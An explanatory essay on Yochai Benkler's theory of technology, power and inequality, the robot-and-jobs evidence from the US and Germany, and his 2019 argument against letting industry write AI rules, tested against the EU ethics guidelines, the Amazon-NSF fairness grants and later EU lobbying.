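# Yochai Benkler on AI, corporate power and keeping industry from writing AI rules

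## Benkler's account of technology and power

Yochai Benkler is a professor at Harvard Law School and a co-director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. He studies how law, technology and ideology distribute power in market societies. His early work was on the internet and the commons, meaning resources that many people may use under shared rules and from which no single owner can exclude them. *The Wealth of Networks* (2006) dealt with commons-based peer production, his term for large collaborative projects, such as Wikipedia or Linux, that run without a firm's orders or market prices. Later he turned to capitalism as a whole. *Reconstructing Class Analysis* (Benkler and Syed, 2024) rethought what class means in a capitalist society, and Harvard Law School's profile *Yochai Benkler* lists a book on capitalism, *The Global Origins of Capitalism*, for 2027. He has written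 little about AI. The main exception is a 2019 comment in *Nature* on industry capture, in which firms steer the research or the rules that apply to them. Most claims about Benkler and AI therefore have to be inferred from his general theory, and they should be labeled as inferences.

### Technology, institutions and inequality

Benkler sets out the theory most compactly in *The Role of Technology in Political Economy*, a set of three blog posts from 2018. Political economy studies how politics and economic power shape each other, rather than treating markets as separate from politics. Benkler asks why incomes have grown so unequal in recent decades and how much technology contributed.

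Benkler says most policymakers believe that technology caused the rise in wage inequality. The economists Lawrence Katz and Kevin Murphy gave this view its standard form in the early 1990s: new machines reward people with more schooling, so wages spread out by education. The theory fitted American data from the 1980s but was a poor fit for the 1990s, when wages picked up at the top and the bottom while the middle stagnated. David Autor and collaborators revised it by looking at tasks instead of schooling. Machines can take over routine tasks, such as pulling a lever on an assembly line or typing figures into a spreadsheet. Creative accounting and cleaning a messy storeroom are both hard to automate, though accounting pays far better. Since many middle-income jobs consisted of routine tasks, automation shrank the middle of the labor market. To explain pay at the very top, economists drew on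 Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstars, in which technology lets the best performer or manager serve a world market, so that being slightly better than the next person brings vastly higher pay.

Benkler disputes two premises behind the model, that technology develops by its own logic, which the model doesn't explain, and that markets pay workers roughly what they add to output. If both hold, nobody chose the resulting inequality, and society can only adapt to it, by educating people faster or by taxing the winners. But wage patterns differed between decades, and between countries with the same technology available. If technology alone explained wages, those patterns should have been much the same.

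Labour economists such as Larry Mishel, Richard Freeman and David Card supplied the main alternative. They argued that a falling minimum wage, deregulation, trade and monetary policy, and a long campaign against unions weakened workers' bargaining power, and that managers and shareholders took the income that workers lost. Benkler regards these economists as allies, but in his view they either leave technology out or treat it only as a distraction from politics. He counters with Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* and its example of Cyrus McCormick, who set out to break the iron molders' union by bringing in pneumatic molding machines that unskilled men could operate.

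Activists for free software and open standards drew a bolder lesson from cases like McCormick's. In its strongest form, the lesson was that winning a fight over the design of technology could do more for people's independence than winning one over labour law. Benkler came out of that movement, but by 2018 he had grown "more skeptical of this stronger claim". He now defends the part of it that he thinks still holds.

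Benkler defines technology as "congealed practical knowledge embedded in material culture". The reference to material culture distinguishes technology from ideas. He points out that finance theory changed greatly between the late 1950s and the mid-1970s, but leveraged buyouts (takeovers that the buyer funds mainly with debt) became possible only with the personal computer and the spreadsheet, because nobody could do the calculations before then. He uses "congealed" to describe a state between solid and liquid. People made the technology through earlier choices and struggles and could remake it, but not quickly.

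Benkler's account also relies heavily on the terms "institutions" and "ideology". Institutions are law, norms, the routines of organisations and people's unthinking habits in dealing with one another. Ideology is the mental frame through which people judge what causes what and what has value.

The model then runs as a loop. At any given time, a technology has affordances and constraints that make some things easier to do and others harder. It could develop along several paths, and institutions and ideology influence which of them attracts money and effort. As investment builds up along one path, the others weaken and become hard to return to. The resulting technology sets the affordances and constraints for the next round.

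Benkler's best illustration is the barcode, which he takes from Bartholomew Watson's study *Barcode Empires*. Scanners gave big retailers such an advantage over small grocers that chains grew in very different market societies. Technology explains that growth, but countries differed in who gained from it. American chains on the Walmart model squeezed both employees and suppliers. In Denmark and Germany the chains shared the gains with both groups, while in Britain and France workers got a share and suppliers lost out. The difference arose from the political coalitions that retailers had to build in each country to deal with labour law and even local zoning.

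One weakness of the model is its vague timing. Technology constrains people in the "short to mid-term" and yields to politics in the long term, but Benkler doesn't say how many years either period lasts. If countries with the same machine end up alike, one can attribute that to the machine's short-term constraints, and if they end up different, to institutions. The model can help researchers decide what to study, but testing it requires a narrower claim backed by data, such as the one about robots in the posts.

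### Two ways to make a profit

The loop does not explain why a firm would develop a technology in one direction rather than another. Benkler answers this in *Power and Productivity* (2019), which describes a continuing struggle in market societies over institutions, ideology and technology, in which people trade off productivity against power. A firm can earn more by producing more, or by taking a larger share of what it and others already produce.

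Suppose that a firm's output is worth 100 and that the firm keeps 20, while workers, suppliers and customers get the other 80. If a better machine raises output to 110 and the shares don't change, the firm keeps 22. If instead the firm weakens its workers' bargaining position and raises its share to 22 per cent, output stays at 100 and the firm also keeps 22. The owners have no reason to prefer one to the other, but everyone else gains 8 in the first case and loses 2 in the second.

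Bar-Gill and Benkler (2021), in *Productivity Versus Power*, describe this choice in the terms of mainstream economics. Firms, consumers and workers all invest in law, technology, perceptions and ideology, and each chooses between investments that raise productivity and investments that raise power by comparing the marginal returns. In simple notation that is not theirs, let *Y* be output and *s* the firm's share, so that the firm keeps *sY*. A dollar spent on raising output earns the firm *s* × Δ*Y*, a dollar spent on raising its share earns *Y* × Δ*s*, and the firm chooses whichever earns more. A strong union or a strict competition authority makes Δ*s* small, so the firm invests in raising output.

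Benkler denies that limits on profit-seeking must slow growth. In remarks to a Harvard conference in December 2025, published as *After Neoliberalism*, he argued that firms will systematically pursue productivity only once taking a larger share of output costs them more than increasing output. As evidence, he said that labour productivity in the Nordic countries grew faster than in the United States and mainland Europe over the four decades before the pandemic. The comparison is suggestive at most, because small, open economies with well-schooled workforces differ from the United States in many ways besides the strength of their unions.

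In *The Role of Law in Capitalism*, Benkler builds this idea from the work of two early twentieth-century economists. Joseph Schumpeter saw that capitalists innovate to win temporary profits above the competitive level. Thorstein Veblen added that businesses do not care whether such profits come from innovation or from "business sabotage", meaning ways of gaining power over rivals, workers or consumers. In Benkler's view, market dependence keeps this struggle for profit and power going, since most households must sell their labour to live and most producers must buy labour, materials and credit in markets. *Structure and Legitimation in Capitalism* (Benkler, 2025) argues that law allocates control over labour, knowledge, natural resources and technology, and that the legal profession then makes the resulting inequalities acceptable, first to lawyers and through them to elites and the public.

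Market dependence also explains the remedy Benkler returns to most often, decommodification, which means making a good available without requiring people to buy it. A worker whose health care does not depend on a job can more easily refuse a bad one. In the notation above, this also reduces Δ*s*.

The distinction is much harder to draw in a workplace than in algebra. A handheld scanner in a warehouse speeds up the picking of goods and also lets the manager see how long each worker stood still. The scanner raises both *Y* and *s*, and the firm's accounts don't separate the two effects. Applying Benkler's distinction to a real technology requires measuring what happened to output, jobs and wages, which economists have done with unusual care for industrial robots.

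### Robots in the United States and Germany

Benkler compared the use of robots in German and American factories in 2018 and again in 2025. He argued that German factories have more robots per worker, but that German workers have not suffered as American workers have, because German law gives unions a role in running the factory.

The American evidence comes from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who estimated local exposure to robots because no one had town-by-town counts. As the National Bureau of Economic Research explains in *Robots and Jobs in the US Labor Market*, they measured how fast 19 industries adopted robots in other countries between 1990 and 2007, and combined this with the location of those industries across American commuting zones, areas within which people live and work. They used adoption abroad so that problems specific to an American industry would not distort the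 measure. In the published version, *Robots and Jobs* (2020), one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* puts the national loss at about 3.3 jobs per robot. The most exposed areas had not followed a different trend before 1990, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper, *Robots and Jobs*, separates the effect of robots from the effects of Chinese and Mexican imports and of offshoring.

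Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, repeated the exercise for 402 German local labour markets between 1994 and 2014, using social security records. They measured each region's exposure by taking the number of robots each industry added per worker nationally, weighting it by that industry's share of the region's jobs, and summing across industries. For each additional robot, they estimated 1.7 fewer jobs in manufacturing and 2.0 more outside it, mostly in business services such as IT, cleaning and security. The net gain of 0.3 jobs is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

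So the totals do differ roughly as Benkler's argument requires, but his summary is less accurate on the details. In 2018 he wrote that manufacturing employment in Germany had not declined despite its robots, although an early version of *German Robots*, by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, had already reported that every robot destroys two manufacturing jobs. In 2025 he said that none of the European studies finds the negative effects seen in America. In the German data, that is true of total employment but not of manufacturing. Some workers also lost earnings. Over twenty years, a machine operator in a heavily exposed industry (at the 75th percentile) earned less than one in a lightly exposed industry (at the 25th), by a total of about 41 per cent of a year's pay.

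Dauth and colleagues directly test whether unions made the difference, and their result is the closest thing to evidence for Benkler's explanation. They split the regions by union membership in 1993. Where membership was below the median, each extra robot per thousand workers was associated with a fall in manufacturing jobs equal to 0.75 per cent of the region's initial employment. Where it was above the median, the fall was 0.26 per cent. The estimated effect of automation on how long workers stayed at their old plant was also about twice as large in the strongly unionised regions. Most of those who stayed because of robots moved to a different occupation within the plant, often a better-paid one.

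This seems to fit Benkler's theory, since the same machines had milder effects where institutions protect workers, but Dauth and colleagues warn that the split need not reflect an effect of unions because the regions may differ in other ways. The estimates are also imprecise. If one uses the more cautious of the paper's two kinds of standard error and treats the two groups of regions as independent samples, the gap between them is smaller than its margin of error. With those standard errors, even the overall loss of manufacturing jobs is not statistically significant at conventional levels.

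Economists who give technology more independent weight have a stronger objection than imprecision. Robots' effect on total employment in Germany is near zero only because of new service jobs, and the union test covers only manufacturing. Those service jobs trace almost entirely to robots in car factories, with an estimated effect of 0.71 for robots in the car industry and 0.07 for robots elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues point out that Germany exports many cars and that one would expect productivity gains to grow with the size of the market. An economist in Autor's tradition can use this to explain the German result without unions. Robots displace people wherever they take over tasks, in Germany as in the United States, and the number of jobs that appear nearby depends on how much more the firm can sell. The results by occupation fit this explanation. Machine operators lost, engineers and managers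 did not, and occupation predicted a worker's fortunes much more strongly than education did.

Benkler could answer that Germany's export strength is partly the product of institutions such as apprenticeships. That may be true, but if every difference between two countries counts as institutional, no evidence could refute the theory, and the 2018 model is again too loose. A concession he made at the time is better supported. He said that new hiring in Germany's robot-heavy industries had slowed, so German institutions were delaying the shock for a generation to give people time to adapt. Dauth and colleagues likewise found that the lost manufacturing jobs were mostly ones that young people would otherwise have taken, and that the young went into services or to university instead.

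The robot studies are consistent with Benkler's explanation but don't establish it. They are strong evidence against the view that a robot has the same effect on employment wherever a firm installs it. They don't test his most ambitious claim, that strong unions lead engineers to design different machines. He cites the German interest in "cobots", robots that work alongside people, but both studies rely on industry data that count robots without recording whether the designers meant them to assist workers or replace them.

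### What Benkler has said about AI

On 8 May 2024 Benkler gave a short opening talk at a Harvard conference on AI. According to the organisers' report, the Ash Center's *Conference on the Political Economy of AI*, he argued that the industry's methods of extracting data favour monopolistic firms, and that these methods both rely on and deepen the imbalance of power between workers and managers. This is recognisably the theory of productivity and power. To take an example that is not Benkler's, suppose a call centre records its best agents and trains a model on the recordings. The model may help new agents solve customers' problems faster. It also moves the experienced agents' know-how into a system the employer owns, which leaves those agents with less to bargain with at the next pay round.

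Zoë Hitzig, an economist and former OpenAI researcher, has made an argument close to this example. *AI and the Concentration of Power*, the Berkman Klein Center's announcement of her 14 April 2026 event with Benkler, describes how AI systems may capture the tacit knowledge of workers and local communities and so concentrate information and power. These are Hitzig's themes, and the announcement lists Benkler as moderator, which does not commit him to her thesis.

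Benkler's fullest statement in his own words is his December 2025 remarks closing the first day of the conference "After Neoliberalism: From Left to Right", dated 11 December in the Ash Center's *VIDEOS*. Acemoglu had spoken that afternoon about how hard it is to steer organic processes. Benkler agreed, but replied that governments have done it anyway, through the US National Institutes of Health and, in China, with clean energy. In *Power and Progress*, Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had stressed the struggle over who receives the gains from a new technology. Benkler went further, arguing that the struggle begins earlier, when people settle which affordances and constraints a technology will have. Two systems might raise output equally, one by making a skilled worker more useful and the other by making the worker unnecessary. Taxing the second and distributing the proceeds would even out incomes,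 but it would not give the worker back any say over the job.

He said less about AI in particular. He mentioned colleagues in the audience who work on public AI, roughly AI that public bodies provide in the public interest, and asked how to make it work and how to govern it democratically, but left both questions open. His programme for the economy as a whole would decommodify basic needs and bring labour markets, credit, knowledge and infrastructure under a large measure of social control, while keeping markets for much else. "Knowledge" could plausibly include AI models, and "infrastructure" could include data centres, but this is an inference.

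Benkler's examples of steering do not fully support his argument. The National Institutes of Health and China's clean-energy policy show that a state can speed up a technology it has chosen. Choosing among designs of the same technology by how each one distributes power is a different and harder task, because officials would have to know in advance how each design would affect different people. For AI, they would need advisers who have that knowledge and do not work for the companies that build AI.

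## The 2019 argument against industry-written AI rules

In May 2019, Benkler addressed the shortage of independent advisers in a *Nature* comment, "Don't let industry write the rules for AI". His main charge was that companies had organised to shape "the science, morality and laws" of AI, as quoted in *Tech Companies Shaping the Rules Governing AI*, the Michael Dukakis Institute's repost of Tom Simonite's Wired article.

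In the Berkman Klein Center's excerpt of *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*, Benkler calls companies' input essential but objects to their power "to frame research on how their systems impact society" and to frame how people judge those effects morally. To take an example that is not his, a company that sells face recognition can tell a legislature how often its system misidentifies people with dark skin. But if the company also persuades everyone that error rates are the thing to study, nobody asks whether the police should use the system at all. Benkler's objection could be an application of his general theory that firms invest in law and ideology as well as in machines, but that link is an inference.

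Benkler sets out most of his remedies in the same excerpt. Governments and other publicly accountable bodies should support independent research and make companies share enough data for outsiders to hold them to account. Organisations that work on fair and beneficial AI must have public funding, peer review and openness to civil society. Benkler also wants more public investment, because he doubts that industry money can fill the gap "without corrupting the process". AIwire's *NSF Gets Pushback on AI Ethics Research* (2019) quotes two tougher proposals from the comment. Governments should use the growing distrust of technology companies as leverage to demand that they place data in protected databases for publicly funded researchers, and should strictly limit industry's role in policy panels.

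### Red lines in Brussels

According to Simonite, the comment cited the experience of Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz. Metzinger was one of 52 experts who spent nine months writing ethics guidelines on AI for the European Commission, which published them in April 2019. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and Airbus, or 26 with the lobby associations, half the group. The group had four experts in ethics and no academic specialist in data protection. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC complained that the software company SAP was in effect represented three times, by its own AI expert, the trade association DigitalEurope and the group's chairman, who sat on SAP's supervisory board.

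The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. In the December 2018 draft, such uses appeared as "critical concerns". Microsoft's head of EU government affairs, Cornelia Kutterer, praised that wording in a public comment. The final text refers to concerns and tensions that developers should weigh and document, and contains neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable".

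Metzinger blamed the industry members. In slides for the European Parliament, he called the guidelines "strongly industry-dominated" (Metzinger, 2019), and he accused companies of ethics washing, by which he meant keeping an ethical debate going to delay or prevent laws. Pachl said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, DigitalEurope's director general and a member of the group, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared. Bonefeld-Dahl would not comment on this to Klöver and Fanta. She told Wired that the group's work had been balanced and not tilted toward industry, and that the group had to avoid the risks of misuse without stopping European innovation.

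The change of wording is documented, but the explanation for it comes from Metzinger and Pachl, who both lost the argument. Haggstrom (2019) supported Metzinger in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, but the two had worked together on passages for the guidelines, so this is not independent confirmation. Members also did not simply side with their employers. Bergmann, who helped draw up the red lines, worked for a company. A section on the long-term risks of AI was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group over it (although Floridi had recently been willing to advise Google on its ethics board).

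The guidelines were also better than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. In an op-ed excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called them a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best in the world on the subject. Klöver and Fanta found them remarkably concrete, for instance in asking developers to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they build anything. cep's policy brief *Ethics Guidelines for AI* called them a useful first step. If Metzinger's account is right, the industry members did little harm to the advice on how to build AI well, but they badly weakened the idea that Europe should not build some kinds of AI. This matches Benkler's distinction between giving input and framing the question.

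The delay in recommending laws may have mattered more than the wording of the guidelines. The guidelines are not binding, and the same group was also supposed to recommend what the law should require. It broke off that discussion in November 2018 because it feared finishing the guidelines late. Klöver and Fanta observed that this suited DigitalEurope, which saw little need for stricter laws. They also suspected that Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a panel of 16 experts, was a substitute for regulation. That suspicion looks mistaken, because in October 2019 the panel called for stronger liability rules and for measures against a list of "ethically indefensible uses of data", including total surveillance. Fortune (2019) reported that the technology lobby was unhappy.

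Limiting companies' seats on the European panel would not have kept Microsoft out of the debate, since it had no seat of its own and worked through DigitalEurope and public comments. Simonite's other main example, in the Michael Dukakis Institute repost, is from Washington state, where there was no panel. Microsoft backed a state senate bill that required sellers of face recognition to let outsiders test it, and opposed a stricter one that would have suspended government use of the technology. The state House then amended the first bill to require independent confirmation, before deployment, that companies' systems worked equally well for all skin tones and genders. Microsoft's Irene Plenefisch testified that this "would effectively ban facial recognition technology". The two chambers could not agree, and the bill failed.

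Plenefisch's claim was partly technical. Legislators needed to know before they voted whether any system on the market could pass such a test, because if the better ones could, she was asking them to give up a workable safeguard. Microsoft was well placed to know, but it had a reason to say that none could. So the usual objection to Benkler, that nobody can write good rules without the firms' expertise, is correct but limited, because it supports his demand for data and independent researchers. It is a better objection to his limit on panel seats, since a company's engineers may be more useful on a panel, where other experts can question them, than off it.

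### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Benkler's American example was a research programme on fairness in AI that Amazon ran with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the basic research in US universities. Natarajan (2019) announced in *Amazon and NSF collaborate to accelerate fairness in AI research* that each partner would contribute up to $10 million over three years. In the first call for proposals, NSF (2019) expected to spend $7.6 million on six to nine projects. Benkler told Wired that the programme showed how the industry was gaining too much influence over how society governs and examines AI.

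NSF chose which proposals to fund. The terms of the call barred Amazon from taking part in peer review or observing it, and allowed it only summary figures such as the number of proposals. NSF stressed this in an emailed reply to Benkler, which AIwire printed. NSF added that the projects would produce open-source tools and public datasets, and that Amazon's researchers would advise a project only if the grant holder agreed.

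NSF left some of the terms out of its reply. Amazon paid its share through its own agreement with each grant holder. It could require reports in a format it chose, along with phone calls, meetings and on-site reviews, although NSF told researchers to disclose nothing confidential. Amazon also received a royalty-free licence to any inventions. Researchers had to release their code under permissive licences such as BSD or Apache. Unless both funders agreed to an exception, they could not use the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code on the same terms. Amazon, like any other company, could therefore build the results into closed products.

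The description of the programme fits Benkler's argument better than any of these terms do. According to the call, funded projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". NSF required every project to show computational innovation and expected a computer scientist to lead it. A sociologist who wanted to ask whether employers should use hiring algorithms at all would have had trouble applying. No one had to tamper with peer review to exclude such a project, because the call had settled what kind of question projects could ask before anyone sent in a proposal. It is less clear that Amazon was responsible, since NSF had its own reasons for wanting people to accept AI, and the call mentions helping the United States to profit from the technology.

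The programme made 34 grants, 21 in the first two rounds and 13 in the third, according to Amazon Science's announcement of the 2022 winners. Some teams in the first round studied racial disparities in health care and the fair distribution of food, according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*. NSF (2021) lists a project that organised members of the public to audit AI systems for bias. In the third round, worth up to $9.5 million, a team at Columbia University worked on discrimination in online advertising auctions and in pricing, businesses in which Amazon has a large stake. That grant suggests the programme did not exist to flatter Amazon.

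Another grant from 2022 illustrates the narrower worry about framing. Researchers at Bowling Green State University set out to explain the risk scores that juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will reoffend, and to check whether the scores work equally well for different groups. Both are worth finding out, but the project largely takes the use of such scores for granted, and some critics want courts to drop them.

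The programme seems to have ended on schedule. Amazon had announced calls only up to 2021, and the last deadline was in August of that year. When NSF (2022) named the final winners, it referred to "all three years of the program". NSF has since archived the programme's page without giving a reason. Nothing there suggests that criticism ended the programme.

Peer review, not Amazon, determined the winners, so the company could not bias results in the most obvious way, by selecting friendly researchers. Subtler influence was still plausible. The call pointed applicants to Amazon's separate research awards, and a scholar hoping for one may hesitate to embarrass the company. But Benkler, as quoted in Wired and AIwire, does not cite any research finding that the money altered. To show bias, someone would have to compare the results of the 34 projects with those of similar projects that NSF funded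 alone. The programme's own documents provide evidence about which questions it invited, and on that point Benkler has a reasonable case.

NSF answered that companies have the data, the computing power and the people who know how AI behaves in use, so researchers with access to them will draw better conclusions. This is probably true, but the terms of Amazon's participation let it offer software and computing power without having to open the data behind its own systems. The grant listings on NSF's website also leave out Amazon's share of the money, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. Benkler's plan would give researchers the data by law, without the partnership.

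That plan depends on governments being better funders than companies, and NSF's later history casts some doubt on that. By late April 2025 the agency had cancelled more than 400 active grants, Miller and Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times. One had funded work on public understanding of AI by Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder. Fiesler got no official explanation but suspected the reason was the word "misinformation" in the grant's abstract. NSF had said it would stop supporting research to combat misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' free speech, according to O'Brien of the Associated Press. A court order restored some awards in June 2025, but in September a judge in another case refused to halt the cancellation of more than 1,600 grants worth over $1 billion (Lakhani, 2025, *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn in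 National Science Foundation grants*).

These grants had the public money and peer review that Benkler asked for. Peer review protects researchers from political preference when an agency awards a grant, but not afterwards. In 2019 Benkler told Wired that governments had to "rediscover their own sense of purpose" as a counterweight to industry, so he did not assume they were already doing the job well. But his published remedies address commercial pressure, and a researcher who depends on one government for money is exposed to political pressure. Grants that officials cannot easily revoke, or funding from several governments, would reduce that risk.

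### Ochigame's article and the Center's own funders

In December 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked for 14 months in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab, made a harsher version of Benkler's argument in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept. A government can leave a technology to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that cost companies little, or restrict and even ban it. Ochigame argued that Silicon Valley promoted "ethical AI" to keep the debate away from restrictions and bans, and that universities lent credibility to the effort.

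Ochigame's best evidence concerns the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement for California's Judicial Council on software that scores defendants before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed any use of such software, and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. Joichi Ito, then the Media Lab's director, privately agreed. He wrote to a hedge fund's co-chair that the Partnership's members "water down stuff we try to say". The final statement did add that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention. Ochigame regards this as an easy concession, since none of the big member companies sold these tools. But because they had no product to protect, the case is a weaker example of commercial motive than face recognition would have been. The article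 gives no count to support its broadest claim, that most well-funded work on ethical AI fits the lobby's agenda.

Ochigame names the Berkman Klein Center once in the article, as an anchor of the $27 million Ethics and Governance of AI Fund together with the Media Lab. Ochigame does not mention Benkler, and most of the first-hand evidence is about MIT. The article includes an interview with Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist at Harvard and Microsoft whose course Ochigame took in 2017. Dwork recalled that Microsoft managers had encouraged her research on algorithmic fairness. The article also criticises what it calls the MIT-Harvard fund, whose first director had led Google's public policy on AI, so some of the criticism applies to the Center. It includes no reply from the Center. The Partnership on AI's *Berkman Klein Center at Harvard University* lists the Center as a partner, which is a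 further tie to the events.

No company appears among the fund's main donors. Knight Foundation (2022) puts the money raised by 2017 at $26 million and names Luminate, Reid Hoffman, the Knight Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Luminate belongs to the philanthropic group of Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn and sat on Microsoft's board. According to Ochigame, most of the money came from these two men. (Omidyar also funds The Intercept, as the article discloses.)

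The Berkman Klein Center says in its *Funding & Support Policies*, last updated in December 2024, that it has no corporate funding now and that past corporate gifts never exceeded 10 per cent of its annual budget. It promises donors no results in return. The Center lists eleven current sources of grants and gifts, including Hoffman, the Knight and MacArthur foundations, and the philanthropy of Craigslist founder Craig Newmark. The NSF is the only government body among them.

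Benkler wrote that organisations working to make AI fair "must be publicly funded". The Center he co-directs does not meet that standard. It comes closer to his demand for openness, since it names its funders, except occasional donors who wish to remain anonymous. The Center's reliance on private money makes his remedy look more expensive, though it has no bearing on whether he was right about Amazon or Brussels. If a well-known centre at Harvard relies mainly on private donors, governments would have to spend much more before they could require every such organisation to be publicly funded.

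## Industry influence on AI research and rules since 2019

Benkler's warning in 2019 relied on a handful of examples. Researchers have since tallied the AI research that companies fund and the evidence they send to regulators, and disputes in Brussels and Washington have also tested his argument. In each dispute, companies may control the research funding, the data or the drafting of rules without controlling the other two, so it helps to consider each separately. None of the cases below is Benkler's own, so any conclusion they suggest about his argument is an inference.

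### Counting papers and comments

Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's, and Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) described industry's lead in data, computing power and skilled staff. Most early studies judged influence by where authors worked. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, instead looked at the funders named in the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers with company funding rose from under 2 per cent in 2015 to 11 per cent in 2020, then slipped to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10 per cent of the papers, while public bodies and non-profits funded 51 per cent.

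Those figures are a lower bound, partly because a salaried Google employee has no grant to acknowledge. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, and the data stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may be publishing more through their own channels, which would reduce their share at conferences without reducing their influence. They also cite an earlier count in which 59 per cent of leading-journal papers on the ethics and social effects of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Part of the gap between 10 and 59 per cent comes from different definitions, since an author can have ties to a company that did not fund the paper.

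Company-funded papers are also more likely to be highly cited. By the measure that Gnewuch and Ruas used, 12 per cent of them were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funders and 2 per cent of papers with no funder. This could mean that company money buys influence, or equally that companies fund researchers who were already well known.

These counts don't show whether funding changed the findings. Testing that would require comparing teams that studied the same question with different funders, ideally with methods fixed in advance. The comparison still wouldn't address Benkler's worry about framing, because every finding could be correct while researchers neglect the questions that no company pays for.

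US federal agencies generally invite public comments before they issue a rule, and critics of industry have warned of "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by flooding the regulator with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested this on 2,664 substantial comments about 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to extract each comment's cited sources, then compared types of commenter, controlling for comment length. Surprisingly, businesses cited fewer sources than most other types of commenter. For a comment of typical length, the estimates imply about 4 citations from a business and nearly 10 from a university. Universities cited roughly eight times as many research articles as businesses.

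Businesses did not rely unusually heavily on their own research either. In Tran and colleagues' figures, 15.6 per cent of the research that businesses cited was their own, compared with 40.3 per cent for universities. This contradicts their discussion, where they write that businesses refer to their own research most often. Businesses did stand out for citing their own preprints (papers posted before peer review), which made up about 64 per cent of their self-citations, compared with 39 per cent for universities, although the business figure rests on only 117 self-citations.

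This is decent evidence against one route to capture. It is only weak evidence about the others, as Tran and colleagues acknowledge, because companies also have large advantages in lobbying, the press and congressional testimony. Tran and colleagues' "business" category covers firms of every kind, and trade associations, which usually represent firms, cited over three times as many legal sources as the firms did. Companies that can get private meetings may also not need to cite sources.

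### Lobbying over Europe's code of practice

In Europe, campaigners obtained some of the papers that companies circulated in private. The dispute concerned general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use for many tasks. The EU's AI Act began to apply to providers of these models in August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice explains how they can comply. The European Commission appointed 13 experts, not companies, to draft the code, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*.

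Companies had closer contact with the drafters than other participants did. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl, draws on interviews with insiders and on confidential lobby papers. The Commission admitted nearly 400 organisations to the process and invited the model providers to separate workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Everyone else had to submit questions through a website, where participants voted on them and officials normally took the top ten. According to the report's sources, the other participants never received the minutes of the providers' workshops. Civil society organisations got one workshop, after the third draft, and officials told them that only minor changes were still possible. Google nonetheless complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders,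 who did greatly outnumber model developers, "heavily outweighed" them.

The clearest example of influence concerns discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, which providers had to identify and reduce, from an optional list of risks they could merely consider. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move to the optional list, and the third draft moved it. The third draft also softened the copyright rules. Instead of having to check the copyright status of datasets bought or borrowed from others, providers had to make reasonable efforts to obtain information about them.

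This evidence is better than the evidence about the red lines removed from the EU's 2019 guidelines, because the companies made their request in writing and the change followed. In 2019, the explanation came from people who had lost the argument. The newer evidence still doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The third draft required providers to look for discrimination only where they could reasonably foresee it and where the risk was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. The second condition repeats the Act's own definition of systemic risk, so the drafters had a legal reason for the change in addition to the companies' request. Corporate Europe Observatory also campaigns against corporate lobbying, and many of its sources were anonymous.

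The group also found a problem with the three outside organisations the Commission had hired to support the drafting. The French consultancy Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while already working on the code. The Centre for European Policy Studies had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the three organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written submissions. This is a smaller role than drafting, but a summary can affect which objections a busy drafter notices. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudsman. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted, said such ties were "not illegal" and did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they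 might be a political problem.

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million trying to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. When the final code appeared in July 2025, technology companies were pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act, but the Commission refused at that time, IAPP reported. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

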